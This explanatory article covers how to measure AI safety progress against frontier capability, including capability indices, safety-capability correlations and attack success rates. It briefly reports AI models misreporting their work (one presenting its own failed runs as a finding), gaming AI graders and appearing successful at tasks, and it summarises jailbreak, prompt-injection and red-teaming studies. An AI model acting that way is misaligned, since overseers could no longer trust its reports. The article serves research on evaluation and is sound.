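# Measuring alignment progress relative to the capability frontier

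## Why a fixed safety test can mislead when models keep improving

Measuring alignment progress relative to the capability frontier means scoring AI safety methods on the most capable current models, instead of on an older model or a fixed test. The usual evidence that AI is becoming safer is a rising score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. That score can rise for years while the newest models become no safer, because they are not the ones being tested.

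*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, and notes that researchers use other definitions too. Under this definition, a chatbot that refuses to help a user make a weapon is aligned, even if the user objects, because its developer wanted it to refuse. Alignment also improves the product, so companies have commercial reasons to work on it.

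A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a stated date. A model at the frontier in spring can lag behind it by autumn. A claim about "the frontier" may or may not include models that developers have built but not yet released. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) focuses on risks that arise at this frontier, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

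A safeguard is a technical measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests or add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Modern AI models learn their procedures during training, which sets billions of internal numbers called weights, so researchers must work backwards from the weights to find out what those procedures are. Guest and colleagues suggest that interpretability could help detect whether a system is being deceptive.

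Oversight means checking what a model does. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as tracking what AI agents do while in use and understanding incidents afterward. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human help. Developers now commonly oversee one language model by having another review its actions and written reasoning.

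### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory develops a method for making models refuse dangerous requests. It first tries the method on the most capable model available, which then refuses 90% of the dangerous requests. A year later, the laboratory has refined the method, and the same model refuses 95%. The laboratory can truthfully report that it has halved the failures. But by then a much more capable model has come out, and with the refined method it refuses only 70%.

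The score on the old model is correct but of little use for judging how safe the new model is. At the frontier, failures have risen from 10 to 30 per 100 requests. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) expresses reliability on a scale that brings out such differences. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines" of reliability, so a 90% success rate is one nine and a 99.99% rate is four. On this scale, the refined method has 1.3 nines on the old model and about 0.5 on the new one.

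A safety method can do worse on a more capable model. The new model might understand requests written in a cipher that the old model could not read, so attackers could use a kind of attack that the method never had to block before. A more capable model may also give more dangerous answers when it fails, so even an unchanged failure rate can mean more harm.

### Absolute progress, relative progress and sufficiency

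The word "progress" covers two different things in this example, and neither of them settles whether the new model is safe enough. Write *S*(*t*, *m*) for the score that a method, in its best version of year *t*, reaches on model *m*. Write *F*(*t*) for the newest frontier model of year *t*, and *R*(*t*) for the lowest score that would make the risk from that model acceptable. Then:

- **Absolute progress** is a better score on a fixed target: *S*(*t*+1, *m*) > *S*(*t*, *m*), with the same model on both sides.
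- **Relative progress** is a better score on each year's newest model: *S*(*t*+1, *F*(*t*+1)) > *S*(*t*, *F*(*t*)).
- **Sufficiency** is a score good enough for the risk at hand: *S*(*t*, *F*(*t*)) ≥ *R*(*t*).

Each can occur without the others, as these invented cases show.

| Invented case | Score on the same old model, year 1 to year 2 | Score on each year's newest model | Score needed in year 2 | What occurs |
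|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method improves, but models outrun it | 90% to 95% | 90% to 70% | 99% | Absolute progress only |
| The method stands still, but new models are easier to protect | 90% to 90% | 60% to 75% | 99% | Relative progress only |
| Nothing improves, but the models can do little harm | 90% to 90% | 90% to 90% | 85% | Sufficiency only |

Relative progress can occur alone when newer models are better at following their developers' rules, so that an old method works better on them without anyone having improved it. The frontier is then safer in one respect, but the improvement shouldn't be credited to the method. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general capabilities.

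One real case comes close to sufficiency without progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the claim probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the risk will stay low only while the models' capabilities remain limited.

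METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how short that time may be. It covers AI systems that do AI research, which could speed up the arrival of stronger models. The review again accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

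Several researchers believe they are seeing the opposite pattern, relative progress without sufficiency. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic described the company's best overall alignment test. One AI model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving. A separate model then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better on this test than the two Claude models from that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. Each gain came with a new model, so it counts as relative progress in the sense above, although Anthropic was grading its own products with a test that Leike calls very imperfect.

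Leike still regards the hard part of the problem as unsolved. Most current methods depend on researchers being able to read and understand what models produce, which they can do today. These methods would work less well on models whose actions people no longer understand. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they plot the author's intuitions rather than data, so the essay is little more than evidence of an informed opinion.

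Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic about the current situation. It describes models that try to appear successful at a task. It finds no sign of deliberate sabotage, but considers the problem serious and says it would end in catastrophe if nobody solved it. This is compatible with Leike's numbers, because a test score can improve from one model to the next while the remaining faults are still serious.

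Sufficiency is hard to maintain because *R*(*t*) changes. AI companies' safety policies account for this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "capability thresholds" among the elements these policies share. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the company must add new protections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives an example from August 2026. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, and it was strengthening its monitoring and security in response. Safeguards that had satisfied OpenAI's policy for earlier models might not satisfy it for Astra, even if they worked exactly as well as before.

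Data from 2025 show the same pattern across the industry, with risk rising while safety scores stayed flat. Concordia AI scored models from 15 developers for capability and safety, and reported the results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about as safe. Over one year, the highest value of Concordia's risk index rose by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control.

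The required score *R*(*t*) also depends on who sets it. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. The developer's required score is lower than the public's because the developer does not bear all the harm from an accident. For the worst risks, there may be no sufficient score. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that most risks become tolerable past some level of reliability, but they deny this of existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term future and allow no second attempt. An assessor who agrees with them can still measure a safeguard's reliability in nines, but cannot specify how many would be enough.

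### Differential progress and the origin of the measures

The idea of judging safety work against capability is older than the current frontier models. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it its best-known form in 2022, borrowing the word "differentially" from a 2002 paper on existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They observe that intelligence can help or harm safety, because a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage in the wrong hands. If a researcher raises a model's score on a safety test with a change that also makes the model more capable in general, nobody can say whether the world is safer on balance. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality".

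Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model becomes more truthful if it knows more facts, if its confidence better matches its accuracy, or if it is more honest. Knowing more facts improves general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

They advise researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety score, and then how much it improves general capability, for instance accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Progress is differential if the method improves the balance between safety and capability. They illustrate this with anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. More accurate image models tend to be better at it anyway, so a method counts as differential progress only if it does better than expected from the model's accuracy.

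This is a good test of whether research counts as safety research, but it does not answer the question in the invented example. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "safety-capabilities ratio" loosely and give no formula for it. More importantly, their two steps do not require testing on the newest model. A method could pass their test by improving the safety of a three-year-old model without adding any capability, yet fail on the models people use today.

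Guest and colleagues came closer to that concern. They wanted society to make more progress on safeguards relative to capabilities, and they warned that some alignment work might do the reverse. They call this the "relative progress problem", which is a different use of the phrase from the one above. They also warned of a false sense of security, and one remedy they suggested was for researchers to say whether a method will remain helpful as AI systems become more capable. An obvious way to find out is to score the method again on each new frontier model.

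Since then several organisations have begun to test current models as they appear. The research group FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of the other two models held. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is broader, with 78 model reports, and the company tests each new release. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index launched on 1 December, rewards models that refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the state of safeguards alongside the growth of capabilities.

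These projects keep the target up to date, but they score models rather than methods, so they can't show which method caused an improvement. If a new model resists attack better than the last one, the cause may be a better filter, a larger safety budget or the model's greater ability to interpret the rules. Scoring a method requires testing the same frontier model with and without it and comparing the results. Outsiders can rarely do this because only the developer can turn off the safeguards.

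No single work appears to propose a complete set of measures of this kind. Leike, for example, names different measures for different branches of alignment research. The four measures below are best understood as separate proposals that share the aim of updating the target as models improve.

- **Robustness at a given level of capability** compares how often attacks succeed against models of similar general ability, and answers the question: are safeguards getting stronger once growth in capability is taken out of the comparison?
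- **Time-to-break** is the working time that a stated kind of attacker needs to defeat a safeguard to a stated standard, and answers the question: how long does the protection on a new model last?
- **Interpretability coverage** is the share of a model's internal activity or behaviour that a method can explain, by a stated test, and answers the question: how much of the newest models do researchers understand?
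- **Oversight accuracy as the capability gap widens** is how often a supervisor, human or AI, correctly judges the work or conduct of a model that is pulling ahead of it, and answers the question: can the supervisor still tell good work from bad?

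## Measuring capability and separating it from safety

Comparing safeguards on equally capable models requires a measure of capability, as does deciding which models belong to the frontier or how much more capable a model is than its supervisor. A capability scale combines the results of many tests into a single number for a model's general ability. Several such scales exist, and they don't always rank models in the same order. Combining a capability score with a safety score is also a problem, because simply dividing one by the other does not work.

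### How the main scales work

A single benchmark makes a poor long-term scale because models soon score close to 100%, and their scores can no longer be used to tell them apart. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first version used nearly 40, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different exams. A pupil with 60% on a hard exam may know more than a pupil with 80% on an easy one. Examiners can work out how much harder the first exam was from the results of pupils who sat both.

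In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates *C*, *D* and *α* together from a table of scores. It uses no information about a model's maker, release date or training.

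The slope determines how quickly scores rise around the 50% point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty better, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve. A model at 170 should score 99.4% on it and a model at 173 should score 99.7%, a difference too small to detect in practice.

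The formula uses only the difference *C* − *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch therefore had to choose where to put the scale, and it set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In theory, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the values have no meaning by themselves, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not mean it is 15% more capable.

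The highest ECI of any model was 173 as of 25 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on an older OpenAI model, *GPT-5.2*. That is 23 points above GPT-5's score from a little over 15 months earlier, a gain of about 18 points a year. Epoch AI estimates a longer-term trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

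Small differences in ECI scores are unreliable. Epoch estimated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5). The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which model scores higher. Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data and recalculates all of them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, used 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, but by late November 2026 Epoch's value for that model was 152.

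METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of this horizon. If that still held, the 23 points gained since GPT-5 would amount to 4.6 doublings, or tasks about 24 times as long. This estimate extrapolates from a rough pattern among older models and is no substitute for a direct measurement.

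Elo ratings, which come from chess, rest on contests between models. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

The Elo formula has the same form as the ECI formula, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. In the AA-3D test, human graders rate interactive 3D scenes. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports November 2026 ratings of 1318 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1271 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If those ratings follow the usual formula, graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. Elo ratings measure what voters like, which is related to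 ability but not identical to it.

### Where the scales disagree

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are a useful test of the scales because they were the two strongest public models in November 2026. They tie on the ECI, as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Fable comes first and Astra second on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Astra comes first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and biology, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

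Epoch staff tested whether a high ECI score carries over to real work. They gave six models tasks from their own daily work and judged the output by the standard they expect of an employee. As Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six met that standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

In an earlier round, from October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each output against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessors of the two models above, scored highest, both averaging 65%. An output with that score still counts as a failed task, since someone would have to reject or correct it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no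 answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between benchmarks and real work. For example, benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the benchmarks.

None of this makes the ECI wrong, because the two tests measure different things. Epoch's work tasks come from one small research organisation, and a model could do badly there while doing well in a hospital or a law firm. An average over many benchmarks can also hide differences in what models do well. When GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, Fable led the version of the index that covers only software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

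Capability scores also depend on how much effort a model puts into a problem, which developers let users set. Mowshowitz points out that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index only at its maximum setting; one step down, it ties with Astra at 62. The ECI avoids choosing a setting by taking a model's best score on each benchmark. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* treats every effort setting as a separate test-taker, uses a different set of benchmarks, and adds human test-takers. It keeps GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but its values for other models differ from the ECI's.

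A researcher separating safety from capability therefore has to choose a capability scale, and the choice can affect the result. Suppose Astra and Fable got the same score on a safety test. By the ECI, they would be equally safe for their capability. By the Intelligence Index, which puts Fable ahead, Astra would be as safe as a somewhat more capable model. The best choice is the scale closest to the danger being studied. For safeguards against cyberattacks, that might be Epoch's index of cyber ability, which includes benchmarks that the general ECI leaves out. It also makes sense to repeat the analysis on a second scale, as Gringras and Salahshoor did with Elo ratings and the Intelligence Index.

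The scale should also contain no safety tests. GDPx fails this condition because alignment is one of its eleven domains. A model that became better aligned would score higher on GDPx, so using GDPx to adjust for capability would subtract part of the improvement the study was meant to find.

### The frontier as a dated set

Gringras and Salahshoor define the frontier as the model with the highest ECI among those publicly available on the date of the test. This is easy to apply, but it picks out a single model even when the top two are too close to separate. It is safer to define the frontier at date *t* as every model with a score of at least *C*_max(*t*) − *d*, where *C*_max(*t*) is the highest capability score among the models that exist at that date and *d* is a margin. Anyone who uses this definition has to state the date, the scale and the margin.

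If the frontier includes every model within 5 points of the top score, it included GPT-6 Astra (166), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162) when GPT-6 Astra led. By 25 November the top score was 173, so the cut-off was 168 and all three had dropped out. GPT-6 Astra had tied for first on the Intelligence Index as recently as 9 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results.

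The change is greater over a longer period. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models when OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025. Less than a year later it ranked 44th of 242, tied with eight others, although the model itself had not become worse. A safety test of GPT-5.2 therefore tested a frontier model in the week of its release but no longer did by November 2026.

The definition also has to say which models count as existing. The public frontier contains only models that people outside the company can use. The full frontier also includes internal models, which a developer has built but not released, so its top score can never be lower than the public one. Access aside, it is hard to establish how far ahead the internal models are, because developers measure them on their own scales. The contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2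 has a chapter on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". Anthropic adapted Epoch's software for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The reference page *Epoch AI* warns that few data points connect Anthropic's version to the public one, so their values can't be compared directly. A developer's internal score of 175, for example, would not mean that its model was two points ahead of the best public one.

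### Why a ratio of safety to capability fails

Hendrycks and Mazeika's phrase "safety-capabilities ratio" suggests dividing each model's safety score by its capability score and treating the model with the higher ratio as safer for its capability. If model A scores 60 on a safety test and 140 on the capability index, and model B scores 65 and 150, their ratios are 0.429 and 0.433, so B rates slightly higher.

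But the zero of the index is arbitrary. Epoch could have moved it up by 100 points, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, without changing any expected benchmark score. Model A would then have an index of 40 and a ratio of 1.5, and model B an index of 50 and a ratio of 1.3. A would rank above B, although neither model has changed. In this example, the order flips if the zero moves up by more than 20 points.

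Temperature has the same problem. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, and converting both figures to Fahrenheit changes the ratio. Moving the zero point changes ratios but not differences. Elo ratings share this limitation with the ECI, since only differences between ratings are meaningful.

Dividing a safety score by METR's time horizon is a mistake even though the horizon has a true zero, a task that takes no time. A safety score expressed as a percentage cannot exceed 100, while the horizon has kept doubling. If two successive models both refused every dangerous request, both would score 100. But if the second had twice the horizon, its ratio would be half the first's, wrongly indicating that safety had fallen.

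### Matched comparisons and residuals

A sound alternative is to compare safety scores only between models of similar capability. If two models are within, say, two ECI points of each other, capability as measured by the ECI cannot explain much of a large difference in their safety. This comparison does not depend on where the zero is or assume anything about how safety changes with capability.

Matching can also show progress over time. Artificial Analysis rates GPT-6.2 Sol, from November 2026, level with GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in September. If the later model resisted attacks much better, growth in general ability would be an unlikely cause. But a model clearly ahead of all others has no match until a rival catches up, and by then the frontier has advanced.

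Regression makes use of all the models at once. A researcher fits a line

predicted safety = *a* + *b* × capability

to a set of reference models, then subtracts each model's predicted safety from its actual score. The remainder is the residual. A positive residual means that the model is safer than others of its capability would lead one to expect. Suppose that the reference models give *a* = −10 and *b* = 0.5. The table applies this line to models A and B, and to a third invented model, C, which is more capable than either.

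| Invented model | Index | Safety score | Score divided by index | The same after moving the zero up by 100 | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 60 | 0.429 | 1.50 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 150 | 65 | 0.433 | 1.30 | 65 | 0 |
| C | 160 | 66 | 0.413 | 1.10 | 70 | −4 |

Models A and B both score exactly what the fitted line predicts. B's five-point lead over A matches its extra capability, so neither score should be credited to special safety work. Model C has the highest safety score of the three but falls four points short of its prediction. Moving the capability index's zero point changes the fitted line to 40 + 0.5 × the new index, but the predictions remain 60, 65 and 70, so these comparisons don't change.

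Residuals have weaknesses too, and some are worst at the frontier. The residuals of the models used to fit the line always add up to zero. If every developer improved its safeguards equally in the same year, and the researcher fitted a new line each year, the residuals would show no progress. A researcher can avoid this by fitting the line once, on models up to a stated date, and measuring all later models against it. But then each new frontier model lies beyond the range of the data, where the line is least reliable.

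Errors in the capability scores add a bias by flattening the fitted line. If safety rises with capability, the line will predict too little safety for the most capable models, so they will appear safer for their capability than they are. The bias is reversed if safety falls as capability rises.

A residual also cannot show that a model is safe enough. If models generally became easier to attack as they became more capable, a new model could score well above the falling trend line and still fail most of the time.

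### The *Safetywashing* study

Whether this adjustment matters depends on how closely safety scores follow capability, which Ren and colleagues set out to measure in 2024. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety. The models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the frontier, so their results are outdated, but the procedure works on models from any period.

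They began with a benchmark matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. The main version had 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

Principal component analysis then reduced the 12 columns to one number per model. It finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. This component explained 70.8% of the variation in the table, which suggests that most of the benchmarks were measuring much the same thing. If they had nothing in common, it would have explained little more than one twelfth. For 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat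 assistants, the figure was 78.3%.

A model's capability score is its position along this component. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B 1.10 and Llama-2 7B −1.86. Another reason to avoid ratios is that dividing by these scores would give Llama-2 7B a negative "safety per capability". An average model, whose score is near zero, would get an enormous one.

Finally, they gave the same models a safety benchmark, arranged its scores so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. Spearman's method compares only the order of the models. The result is 100% if ranking the models by safety gives the same order as ranking them by capability, and −100% if it gives the reverse order.

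Ren and colleagues included MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversations in which a language model grades the answers, as an alignment benchmark because its grading should reflect human preferences. Its scores had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, and Chatbot Arena's had a correlation of 62.1%. Ren and colleagues also knew or could estimate the training compute for 21 of the 26 models. When they used it in place of the capability score, the correlations were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A company could therefore raise its score on these alignment tests just by training a larger model.

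Ren and colleagues offered two comparisons for judging whether such correlations are high. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They counted anything below 40% as low, and recommended reporting the capability correlation of every new safety benchmark.

MT-Bench's 78.7% is a correlation with a composite of twelve benchmarks, in which much of the noise cancels out. A fairer comparison is therefore the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the same composite, rather than the 67.5% average, which describes pairs of single benchmarks, each with its own noise. The explained variance is 0.708, and its square root is 0.84, so the typical correlation is about 84%. MT-Bench is a little below that and still looks much like another capability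 test. Chatbot Arena, at 62.1%, is further below the typical capability benchmark than the comparison with 67.5% suggests.

There are also only 26 models, so a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 90% around MT-Bench's correlation, and of about zero to nearly 70% around a correlation of 40%. Many of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. The threshold can serve as a rough guide, but a benchmark at 35% and one at 45% may not differ at all.

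Another objection is that both benchmarks reward answers that people prefer, and people prefer competent answers. An advocate of alignment research could reply that this shows only that MT-Bench is a bad test of alignment, and that a capable model might please its users while pursuing aims its developer never intended. Ren and colleagues partly anticipate this reply, writing that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust these scores as evidence of safety, but much weaker support for its suggestion that alignment itself may not be a distinct research problem.

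Later work has used the approach more than it has tested it. Gringras and Salahshoor name the study as the closest model for their audit, which examines claims about capability instead of safety. More recent data on other kinds of safety show a weaker link with capability. Concordia AI found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about as safe, and the UK AI Security Institute has found almost no correlation between capability and robustness to attack. These results do not refute the 2024 figures, because resisting an attacker is a different property from giving answers that people like.

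### Correlations among frontier models only

The correlation between capability and safety also depends on the range of models tested. The 2024 study included models from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with a capability score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, with 4.85. Over such a range, differences in capability are large enough to detect despite almost any noise. Among frontier models alone, these differences are small, while other influences on safety, such as a developer's choice of filters, are just as large. The correlation is therefore weaker among frontier models, even if capability affects safety in the same way.

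Similarly, height strongly predicts basketball ability in the general population, but far less among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the correlation among all models, and let *u* be the spread of capability among the frontier models, measured by the standard deviation, divided by the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the frontier models is

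*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

MT-Bench's correlation of 78.7% would fall to 54% in a group of models with half the spread, and to 30% with a quarter of the spread, which is "low" by the 40% threshold. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and is only approximate for Spearman's.) A developer could therefore make a safety benchmark look independent of capability just by leaving out the weaker models.

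Errors in the capability scores weaken the correlation further. With a margin of 5 ECI points, all the frontier models lie within 5 points of each other, and the 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.7 points wide, so much of the models' apparent order could be due to chance. A correlation computed on frontier models should therefore be reported with the number of models, their spread in capability and an uncertainty interval. The slope of the regression line is often more informative, because leaving out the weaker models makes it less precise but does not change it systematically.

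Even a truly low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation of about zero, and a test of something stable but irrelevant, such as how often a model uses semicolons, would too. A low correlation can also arise from two strong effects that cancel out, for instance if greater capability helped models recognise dangerous requests and equally helped attackers extract dangerous answers.

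The alignment part of GDPx shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes figures from SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the benchmark, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. The two models tie on the ECI, so general capability as the ECI measures it cannot explain the fourfold difference. Much of Astra's advantage came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. These are real merits, but Mowshowitz, going by his own impressions and other users' reports, calls Astra "pretty misaligned" and says it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. Settling which view is right would require checking whether a model's score on the test predicts how it behaves in ordinary use, which a correlation with capability cannot show.

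## Robustness to attack at a given level of capability

Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a compliant answer. If a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, tries 50 harmful requests and gets usable answers to 10, the rate is 20%. The rate depends on the red team as well as the model, and a less skilled team might have managed only 5% against the same safeguards.

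The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*

which is 40% for 25 attempts and 87% for 100. Success against real models rises in a similar way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models.

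Some studies divide successes by attempts instead of requests, which gives much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition with 13 models. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. The 35% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying.

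### The capability-gap model

To compare safeguards at a given level of capability, researchers need to know how capable the attacker and the target are. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the attackers, so that the same test could measure the capability of both. They took 22 open models, removed the training that would have made them refuse to carry out attacks, and tested them against 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

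Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The researchers used up to four published attack methods for each pair of attacker and target and kept the highest success rate. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. All targets received the same written safety instructions, so the experiment did not test them exactly as their developers deploy them.

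An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, and more capable targets were successfully attacked less often. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted attacking ability better than scores in science and engineering did. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness may explain this, but they did not measure it directly.

Their formula uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds, written logit(*p*), are the natural logarithm of that number. The capability gap is the difference between the log-odds of the two exam scores, and the log-odds of attack success are a straight-line function of the gap:

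gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

The slope *k* determines how quickly the attack success rate falls as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. The intercept *b* gives the success rate when the two are equally capable.

In the simplest case, *k* = 1 and *b* = 0. If attacker and target both score 0.62, the gap is zero and the attack succeeds 50% of the time. If the target scores 0.80, the gap is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90 and the success rate falls to 29%. The median values that Panfilov and colleagues found across their targets, *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, give a lower success rate unless the attacker is far more capable than the target. The table applies both pairs of values to a model that scores 0.62, like the strongest attacker in the study, and to a human attacker, whom they assumed to score 0.898.

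| Attacker's score | Target's score | Success rate with *k* = 1, *b* = 0 | Success rate with the median values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.898 (human) | 0.62 | 84% | 89% |
| 0.898 (human) | 0.80 | 69% | 64% |
| 0.898 (human) | 0.898 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.898 (human) | 0.95 | 32% | 11% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude from such figures that human red teams will become less effective once models surpass human ability. This assumes that people will keep using attacks like the automated ones of 2025 and won't find better ones. In the study, stronger attack methods succeeded across larger capability gaps.

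Log-odds fitted the data noticeably better than subtracting one exam score from the other. Subtraction is simpler, but it treats a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 as equal to a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, even though the second removes nearly all the remaining errors.

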